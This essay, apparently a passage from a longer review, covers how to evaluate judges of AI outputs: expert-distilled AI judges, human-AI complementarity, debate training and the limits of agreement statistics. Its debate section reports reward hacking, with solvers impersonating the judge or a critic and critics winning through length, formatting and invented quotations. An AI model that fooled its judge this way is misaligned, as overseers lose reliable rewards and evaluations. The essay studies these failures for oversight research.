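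Experts may find it easier to rule out an answer than to choose one, but ruling one out can still be hard. A cardiologist who rules out heart disease in a puzzling case has to be right about a hard question in their own field. Specialists' fields also overlap, and many questions have no natural list of options. Yin and colleagues discuss both problems and suggest that engineers could use the method to trace a bug, with each team confirming that its own component isn't the cause.

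### Copying an expert panel

Experts could instead put their standards into an AI judge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that the company Forum AI developed to do this for answers about the news. Senior experts explain how they judge particular answers, and staff turn the explanations into written standards. Other experts use the standards to label a set of examples. The developers then adjust an AI judge until it reproduces those labels, and test it on examples it has not seen.

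Goldfarb and colleagues measured agreement between two experts with Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. They set 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value. They scored the AI judge with F1, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Judgment | Agreement between two experts (α) | AI judge against settled expert labels (F1) |
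|---|---|---|
| Type of source, six categories | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Source controlled by a state | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Answer roughly neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different scales, so the 0.97 doesn't mean that the AI judge was better than the experts. A careful layperson could also look up whether a website is a news outlet or a think tank. Judging neutrality is closer to the expert judgment that is hard to teach, and the result there is fairly good.

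The developers also asked two AI coding agents to build judges of source quality without expert help. The expert-guided judge agreed well with the experts about which sources were bad (κ = 0.79), while the agents' judges scored 0.30 and 0.03. Goldfarb and colleagues take this as evidence that good prompting can't replace the experts' reasoning. But the agents' judges had no expert labels and didn't know which categories the panel counted as bad, so the comparison shows only that a judge does better when told what the experts want. A fairer test would give them the same labels without the written reasoning, or just the panel's definitions.

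Agreement was weaker on the overall quality of an answer's sources. The expert-guided judge's ranking correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' ranking, though this was better than the other judges' 0.14 and 0.16. A company that used these scores to choose between answers would often choose differently from the experts.

Goldfarb and colleagues say that expert consensus is not the same as truth, and that another panel might set different standards. An error in the standards would affect every verdict the AI judge gives. An expert who labels answers by hand with a mistaken standard affects only the answers they see, and colleagues may notice. With the AI judge, developers would see high agreement with the panel because the judge had copied the panel's mistake.

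The developers did not give the written standards to lay judges, and Russell and colleagues did not give their guidebook to any either, so neither study shows whether laypeople can learn the skill from written rules.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

When people and AI raters make different mistakes, combining their ratings might be more accurate than using either alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on fact-checking, where the AI rater was more accurate than people. People became more accurate with AI help, but still did worse than the AI alone. The best combination used the AI's rating when the AI was confident and an AI-assisted person's rating otherwise. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off on the same data they used to measure the result, so the advantage may be smaller on new items.

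How much such a system can gain is easy to work out:

gain over AI alone = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items)

If people judge the 10% of items that the AI has low confidence in, and get 60% of them right where the AI would get 50%, overall accuracy rises by one percentage point. People must be more accurate than the AI on those items, but not in general. If they are less accurate on those items, sending them to people lowers overall accuracy.

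Later studies on a wider range of tasks found little benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared more than 420 people with the majority answer from 20 runs of GPT-5-mini. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of items, so choosing between their answers could have improved on the AI's accuracy by at most 8.9 points, and choosing by confidence improved on it by 0.4 points.

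Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on eight sets of safety-related tasks. They saw considerable room for improvement from combining human and AI judgments, but the combinations they tried added little, on average, to the better of the two alone. AI assistance also made people less likely to correct the AI's errors, even where it raised their overall accuracy.

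Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a person is useful in such a system. Someone who copies the AI on every item will score as well as the AI and contribute nothing. A trained lay judge who is right less often could be more useful if their correct answers fall where the AI is wrong. None of these studies trained people specifically on items that the AI gets wrong, and the 8.5-point gap between the actual and possible gains is a good reason to try.

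The arrangement also depends on the AI being unsure about the items it gets wrong. If it is confidently wrong, it keeps the item and no person sees it. Experts would have to check, using items with known answers, whether its confidence is justified, and repeat the check whenever the model changed.

### Debates that an AI judges

The most radical alternative is to have an AI, rather than a person, give each verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which one AI model judged another. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking means learning to get the reward without doing the task properly.

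The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was right and stayed fixed during training. In the debate version, a second copy of the trained model criticised the solution before the judge decided. If six of the judge's eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

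| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge, after reading a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The debate recovered about 45% of the gap between an AI judge and the true answers, but that is only two percentage points. The critic made a more important difference later in training. Without one, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

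Debate also had a hacking problem. Critics who could write as much as they liked won almost every time by being long-winded, so the researchers limited them to 150 words or fewer. Even then, critics resorted to bold type and quibbles about the wording of the problem. With a weakened judge, they invented quotations, but letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think debate training normally leads players to fool the judge unless somebody restricts them. They report that a concurrent study by Wells and others found that critics exploited the judge more as training went on, even though the solver became more accurate.

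Two further experiments suggest that the judge was partly holding the method back. In the first, the researchers used the true answers to train a critic to say whether solutions were correct, and it learned to do so accurately. In the second, they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent. These results support using better judges, although they don't show that human judges would be easier to convince.

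In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect each generation of AI to judge the training of the next, partly because a single attempt at a task can now run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). People would still design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules when something goes wrong. Reading a million words at 250 words a minute takes almost 67 hours, so it is hard to see how people could judge every attempt.

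Designing the rules and auditing the results still take judgment. Without an answer key, the researchers could have noticed that critics were winning too often, but they needed the key to confirm that accuracy had collapsed and that the word limit prevented the collapse. For tasks without a key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge instead. If that judge is prone to the same mistakes as the weaker one, an experiment could look successful even though both judges were fooled.

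How well an audit works depends on the auditor's skill. Suppose 1% of the AI judge's verdicts reward a wrong answer, and a person audits 300 verdicts chosen at random. An auditor who recognises 90% of these errors has about a 93% chance of finding at least one, while an auditor who recognises 10% has only about a 26% chance. The audit comes after a whole training run in which the solver could learn to make its wrong answers convincing, so the errors the auditor has to recognise will be among the hardest.

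## What agreement with an expert does and does not show

Someone who audits an AI judge needs to have shown some skill, usually through a record of agreeing with experts. How much skill that record shows depends on why the auditor and the experts agreed.

In *Epistemology Naturalized*, W. V. O. Quine (1969) described the sentences people agree on most easily, which he called observation sentences. All speakers of a language give the same verdict on such a sentence when their senses receive the same stimulation. "It's raining" comes close, because people standing in the rain will agree with it whatever their past experience. Quine held that scientific theories are tested against observation sentences, because people who disagree about a theory can still agree on them.

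Which sentences count as observation sentences depends on the community. Quine's test for membership in a community is whether someone can converse fluently with its members, which is a matter of degree, and he allowed that specialists can have observation sentences that the public lacks. "That's a melanoma" may be close to an observation sentence among experienced dermatologists, who can often tell at a glance, but it isn't one for a group that includes people who have never seen a melanoma.

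Training seems to move a judge from the community of laypeople into the smaller community of experts. Before training, the judge and a dermatologist give different verdicts on the same photograph. If they agree afterwards, the judge may still not see what the dermatologist sees, so their agreement alone may not justify trusting the judge's next verdict as one would trust a report of rain. Debate and amplification rely on similar trust in lay judgments when they end in leaf questions that laypeople are supposed to be able to answer.

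But Quine's criterion covers what people would say in all circumstances, while a test covers only the photographs in it. In his earlier book *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people who say "gavagai" when they see a rabbit. In his example, a certain fly lives only near rabbits, so a local who spots the fly may agree to "gavagai" without having seen the rabbit. The local will be right as long as the flies stay with the rabbits. A judge can agree with an expert in the same way, by relying on something that usually accompanies what the expert looks for.

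### Two rules that fit the same answers

Suppose a trained judge follows the rule that dark, irregular moles are dangerous. The rule gives the same verdicts as a dermatologist on typical melanomas and typical harmless moles, but it fails on unpigmented melanomas, which can be pink or the colour of the surrounding skin. A test made up only of typical cases can't show whether the judge is using this rule or the dermatologist's criteria, however many cases it includes.

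A random sample of lesions may have to be large to include any exceptions. If 4% of melanomas lack pigment, a test with 25 melanomas has a 36% chance of containing no unpigmented ones. The test would need 74 melanomas to bring that chance below 5%, and even then a single miss would look like an ordinary mistake.

Ludwig Wittgenstein described the general problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil who has learned to add two continues the series correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is still doing the same thing. Saul Kripke gave a sharper version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), using an invented operation called "quus". It gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If someone has never added numbers as large as 57, all their past sums fit both rules. Kripke's sceptic argues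 that nothing else about the person settles which rule they meant, not even what went through their mind.

Lay judges pose a milder problem than Kripke's, because an experimenter who suspects that a judge is using the mole rule can test this by showing the judge an unpigmented melanoma. The danger comes from rules that nobody has thought to test and that an AI system might learn to exploit.

Kripke's own solution suggests a reply. On his reading of Wittgenstein, people say that a child has learned to add when the child's answers agree with theirs often enough, and no deeper fact about the child makes this true. A lay judge who agrees with dermatologists would then have learned their rule, in the only sense available. But agreement on old cases justifies calling someone competent only until a new case shows otherwise. If the child says that 68 + 57 is 5 and won't accept correction, people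 stop saying that the child can add. Diagnosing melanoma also differs from addition because a biopsy can prove all the dermatologists wrong.

### Learning to see and learning to talk

Training might change what a judge sees, not just supply a shortcut. Norwood Russell Hanson argued in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that observation depends on what the observer already knows. A physicist sees an X-ray tube where a beginner sees glass, metal and wires. Thomas Kuhn made a similar point in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) about photographs of particle tracks, in which a student sees broken lines and a physicist sees a record of familiar events.

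In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Michael Polanyi describes a medical student taking a course in reading chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart and ribs, and can't connect the radiologist's remarks about the lungs with anything in the picture. After weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to forget the ribs and see the lungs.

Quine thought that Hanson, Kuhn and Polanyi played down evidence too much. When a beginner and a physicist describe an apparatus differently, they can fall back on words that both accept, such as "glass" and "wires". This keeps a common ground for observation, but it doesn't help a non-expert judging moles, who may already agree with the dermatologist that a patch on the mole is pink but disagree about whether that kind of patch is dangerous.

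The experiments on medical images suggest that practice can change how things look, which fits Polanyi's account. But the student Polanyi describes also had a radiologist's commentary for weeks, while most trainees in the experiments were given little more than the right answers, for an hour or two. After such training, a lesion can look different to a trainee but still not look the way it does to a dermatologist.

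Polanyi's student learned to see things and to talk about them at the same time, but a person can also learn to talk like a specialist without learning to do the specialist's work. The sociologist Harry Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades when he took part in a test of whether they could tell him from one of their own. In the test, reported in 2006, one gravitational-wave physicist wrote a set of questions, and Collins and a second physicist answered them. Nine researchers in the field then compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell which came from the physicist, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

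Collins calls this interactional expertise, fluency in a field's language without the ability to practise in it. His test is more demanding than matching verdicts, because candidates have to answer open questions in their own words. Someone who knew only the mole rule would probably fail it quickly. But a written test can't show whether Collins could recognise a real signal in a detector's output. He belongs to the community of gravitational-wave physicists by Quine's criterion of fluent conversation, yet they may well have observation sentences on which he couldn't give a verdict. By contrast, many people who learn to read images through practice give fairly accurate verdicts but can say little about them.

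### Averages over easy and hard items

Suppose that 90% of the items in a test are easy and 10% are hard. A lay judge agrees with the expert on 98% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones. Overall agreement is

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.932

If the judge and the expert each say "yes" half the time, they would agree on 50% of items by chance, so kappa is

(0.932 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.86

Any kappa above 0.80 counts as "almost perfect" on one widely used scale. But this judge is guessing on the hard items, and kappa for those items alone is 0.

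| Share of hard items in the test | Overall agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 93.2% | 0.86 |
| 30% | 83.6% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 74% | 0.48 |
| All | 50% | 0 |

The judge's skill is the same in every row, and only the choice of test items changes. A judge can also do worse than guessing on the hard items. If they are all exceptions to the judge's rule, as unpigmented melanomas are, the judge gets them all wrong. If hard items made up 10% of the test, overall agreement would still be 88.2% and kappa 0.76.

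An overall score is just as bad at showing improvement. If training raised agreement on the hard items from 50% to 70%, the overall score would rise by only two points. An experimenter could easily mistake that for noise, or for slightly more careful work on the easy items.

Reporting the hard items separately solves this if there are enough of them. In a test of 200 items with 20 hard ones, a guesser will get between 6 and 14 of the hard ones right about 96% of the time. A judge whose true accuracy is 70% would typically score 14, which is within that range. With 200 hard items, a guesser would usually score between 43% and 57%, so a score of 70% would be convincing.

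### Right verdicts without the right reasons

Even good agreement on hard items doesn't show how the judge reached the verdicts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that research on oversight has focused mostly on whether judges reach the right yes-or-no decision, and much less on whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution has found the actual flaw.

They put together written solutions to questions in medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban, with notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. AI models then had to say whether each solution (or, in some sets, each sentence) was correct and identify any error. No lay judges took part, though experts did some of the same tasks for comparison.

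| Material | Verdict, best model (F1) | Verdict, experts (F1) | Error identified, best model | Error identified, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Contract and evidence law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The verdict and error columns use different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show exactly how often a judge reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Comparing the models is more informative. On solutions to GPQA questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at identifying the errors. Someone choosing a judge by verdicts alone would have missed this difference.

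One set contained only arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model explained the flaw in 40% of them, while expert programmers' explanations matched the reference explanation only 26% of the time. Recchia and colleagues suggest that such arguments may have more than one reasonable criticism. They also used another AI model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and that model could have made mistakes.

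A judge can also reach a correct verdict by accepting someone's claim without checking it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of their AI judges' correct verdicts to see how often each judge had worked through the problem itself. The table shows the two pairings in which the critic hadn't helped.

| AI judge | Checked, without a critic | Checked, with a critic | Effect of full debate on the judge's score |
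|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% | −0.2 points |

(The ranges cover the formats with and without later rounds of argument.) Neither change in score was statistically significant, so the scores alone did not reveal that the critic had greatly changed how the judges reached their verdicts. They had begun to treat the critic's opinion as testimony. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges checked in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic.

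Accepting testimony is reasonable when the witness is reliable, as when patients follow a doctor's advice, but these critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge who defers to a critic also has no protection if the critic starts to lie. Poor critics and unchecked claims occurred together in both failed pairings, so Elasky and colleagues can't separate their effects. A review of written responses also misses any checking that the judge didn't write down.

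Wrong verdicts can be just as informative. In their 2024 study of weak AI judges, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly. Half were logic puzzles, which state facts (such as "Fae is a cat") and ask what follows from them. In 11 of these 12, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use this.

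Reading the correct objection and still voting the other way is a different problem from the missing quotes that misled Khan's judges. Better debaters could supply missing quotes, but they would do less to fix this problem, which training might address. Kenton and colleagues read only failures, so their review can't show how many of the right verdicts also depended on bad logic.

The other 12 debates came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods from models. In six of these debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient interpretation. Calling all six verdicts mistakes assumes that the answer key's interpretation is the only reasonable one.

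### Mistakes that experts share

Expert labels are usually least reliable on the items that matter most, such as the retina photographs and GPQA questions on which specialists disagreed. This puts a limit on what agreement can mean. Suppose the expert labels on a set of hard yes-or-no items are right 80% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with 80% of them. A judge who is right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the experts', would agree with

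0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

or 62%. Above 80%, a judge can agree with more labels only by making some of the same mistakes as the experts. Someone who had learned to copy the experts perfectly would score 100% and be wrong on a fifth of the items.

Adding more experts corrects this only if their mistakes are independent. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) argue that annotators, the people who label data, may lean towards different categories, at least on harder items, rather than differing only through random lapses of attention. The researchers also show that, with one learning algorithm then in common use, unreliable labels on hard items in the training data could lead to wrong predictions on uncontroversial ones. This result is about algorithms of that time, but it is a reason to test whether people who train on doubtful hard labels get worse at easy items too.

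According to *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014), high agreement between annotators is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. It isn't sufficient because annotators can agree by making the same mistakes. Two people who always gave the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions would agree perfectly. In a less extreme case, annotators marking names in texts tended to miss the same hard-to-spot ones, so they agreed more often than their accuracy justified.

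High kappa isn't necessary for accuracy either. Passonneau and Carpenter calculate a kappa of −0.05 for two annotators who are each 90% accurate on a task where 95% of items belong to one category. Their calculation uses 90% as the rate of agreement. If the annotators' mistakes are independent, the two annotators would agree on 82% of items and kappa would be about 0.25, which is still very low given their accuracy.

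Passonneau and Carpenter's alternative is a statistical model that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene devised in 1979 to combine several doctors' accounts of the same patients. It estimates how common each category is and how often each annotator confuses one category with another. It then calculates the probability that each label is correct.

In one example, 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two annotators label an item category 1, and a third, more accurate annotator labels it category 2. The first two mislabel 40% and 30% of category 2 items as category 1. For each category, the calculation multiplies the category's share of items by the probability that each annotator would give the label they gave if the item belonged to that category. It then compares the two products.

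| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all items | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| First annotator says 1 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Second annotator says 1 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Third annotator says 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

The probability of category 1 is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, so the majority is probably wrong.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowd workers' labels for the meanings of 45 English words in context, with up to 25 labels per sentence. It gave confident labels for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. The crowd labels cost less than half as much as labels collected the conventional way.

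The model assumes, however, that an annotator's chance of a mistake depends only on the item's true category. Suppose three dermatologists each classify about 90% of lesions correctly, half the lesions are melanomas, and all three dermatologists call a certain lesion harmless. The model gives a 99.9% probability that they are right. If the lesion is an unpigmented melanoma of a kind that all three usually miss, that figure is far too high, and adding a fourth dermatologist with the same weakness would raise it further.

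### Agreement about what is difficult

A pattern of agreement can be more informative than a single score. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue that two groups probably measure much the same thing if they agree with each other about as often as the members of one group agree among themselves, and if both have trouble with the same items. Nakamura and colleagues count this as evidence of validity but don't claim that it proves the labels true.

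The test used 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. Thirteen language models labelled the texts using written instructions, and three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the same texts without discussing them. Each label was a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a text was about fiscal policy.

| | Seven studies on which people agreed more | Seven studies on which people agreed less |
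|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (α) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Agreement between models and people (α), except the oldest model | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Models matched the third person when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models matched the third person when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |

When three people disagree about a yes-or-no label, they always split two to one. The last row therefore means that the models sided with the majority on about two-thirds of the contested texts. This is better than tossing a coin, though a model could have achieved part of this result by favouring the more common label.

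Some of the difficulty came from the instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the definitions for one study, agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed more with people, but two of the weaker ones did worse. Before spending weeks training lay judges, it is worth checking whether experts agree on what the question means.

The evidence is weaker for lay judges than for models. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 online workers, who disagreed most on the texts that divided the researchers and the models. But the workers agreed with the researchers less often than the models did. People can therefore struggle with the same items as better judges without being good judges themselves.

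The researchers weren't trained as a coding team, and they say their results don't compare models with trained experts. They wrote the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, which may have made the instructions easier for models to follow. A check with the original, more detailed instructions from three studies gave similar results.

How strongly agreement counts as evidence also depends on the concept. Whether a speech is "emotive" may be just a matter of how careful readers would describe it, so if trained readers agreed, there might be nothing further for them to get wrong. (The three researchers agreed on this question no more often than they would have by chance.) But whether a mole is cancerous doesn't depend on what judges say, so they could all agree and still be wrong.

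A mistaken rule can still show up in which items a lay judge finds hard. Someone who thinks that only dark, irregular moles are dangerous will feel sure that a pink lesion is harmless, while dermatologists may hesitate. An experimenter could ask lay judges how confident they are about each item and compare their confidence with how much the experts disagree. A judge who is confident where experts are divided is probably relying on different features from the ones the experts use.

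### Tests that go beyond agreement

Hard items are most useful when experimenters choose them to separate one rule from another. An expert could list the shortcuts a beginner might learn, then pick items on which each shortcut gives the wrong answer. A few such items are enough. A judge who recognises 80% of unpigmented melanomas has a 97% chance of recognising at least six out of ten, while one who recognises only 10% has about a 0.01% chance. The test should also include harmless pink patches, or a judge could pass by calling everything pink dangerous. The training set should leave out all items of the kind being tested, not just the photographs used in the test. Otherwise, the judge may have only learned an extra rule that pink patches can be dangerous too.

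A test like this covers only the shortcuts somebody thought of. Asking judges for their reasons can uncover others, but reasons are hard to mark. The experts in FindTheFlaws often described errors differently from the reference notes, and someone with Collins's fluency might give excellent reasons for verdicts they couldn't reach alone. People who learned by practice may judge well without being able to explain why. Asking for reasons can also change the verdicts. When Kenton and colleagues had AI judges reason in writing before deciding, accuracy fell or stayed about the same.

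Judges could instead point to the flaw, which is easier to grade than an explanation. In a ten-step solution with one bad step, a judge who guesses will find the bad step 10% of the time, but will get a yes-or-no verdict right 50% of the time. A judge who rejects most flawed solutions but rarely finds the bad step is reacting to something other than the flaw.

Altered cases test what a judge reacts to without asking the judge to explain. The experimenter takes a flawed argument, repairs the flaw and leaves everything else alone, then shows the judge both versions at different times. The judge passes only by rejecting the flawed version and accepting the repaired one. Someone who rejects everything gets half of the items right but passes none of the pairs, and someone who guesses passes a quarter of them. The experimenter can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the tone of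 the argument or the order of its points, and see whether the verdict changes.

Such changes are easy to make in text but harder in images. A photograph of an ordinary melanoma with the colour removed may not look like a real unpigmented melanoma, and a dermatologist would have to confirm the right verdict. Planted errors in text can also be unrealistic. Recchia and colleagues warn that theirs may differ from the errors of a model that has learned to deceive.

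Of these tests, only comparison with later outcomes doesn't depend on an expert's opinion, and only it could show that a lay judge is better than the expert. Biopsies settle many questions about moles, and running a program shows whether it crashes. The cases on which the judge and the expert disagree show which of them is more accurate. Suppose they disagree about 40 lesions and biopsies support the judge on 28. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

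Outcomes are often missing where they would be most useful. Doctors usually biopsy only the lesions that someone finds suspicious, so a melanoma that both the judge and the dermatologist consider harmless may be missing from the comparison. Finding those shared mistakes would require following patients for years or taking biopsies from some people who seem healthy. An AI system's bad answer may likewise go unchecked if it convinces everyone. Developers can quickly learn whether a program runs, but they have little need for a lay judge on questions like that.
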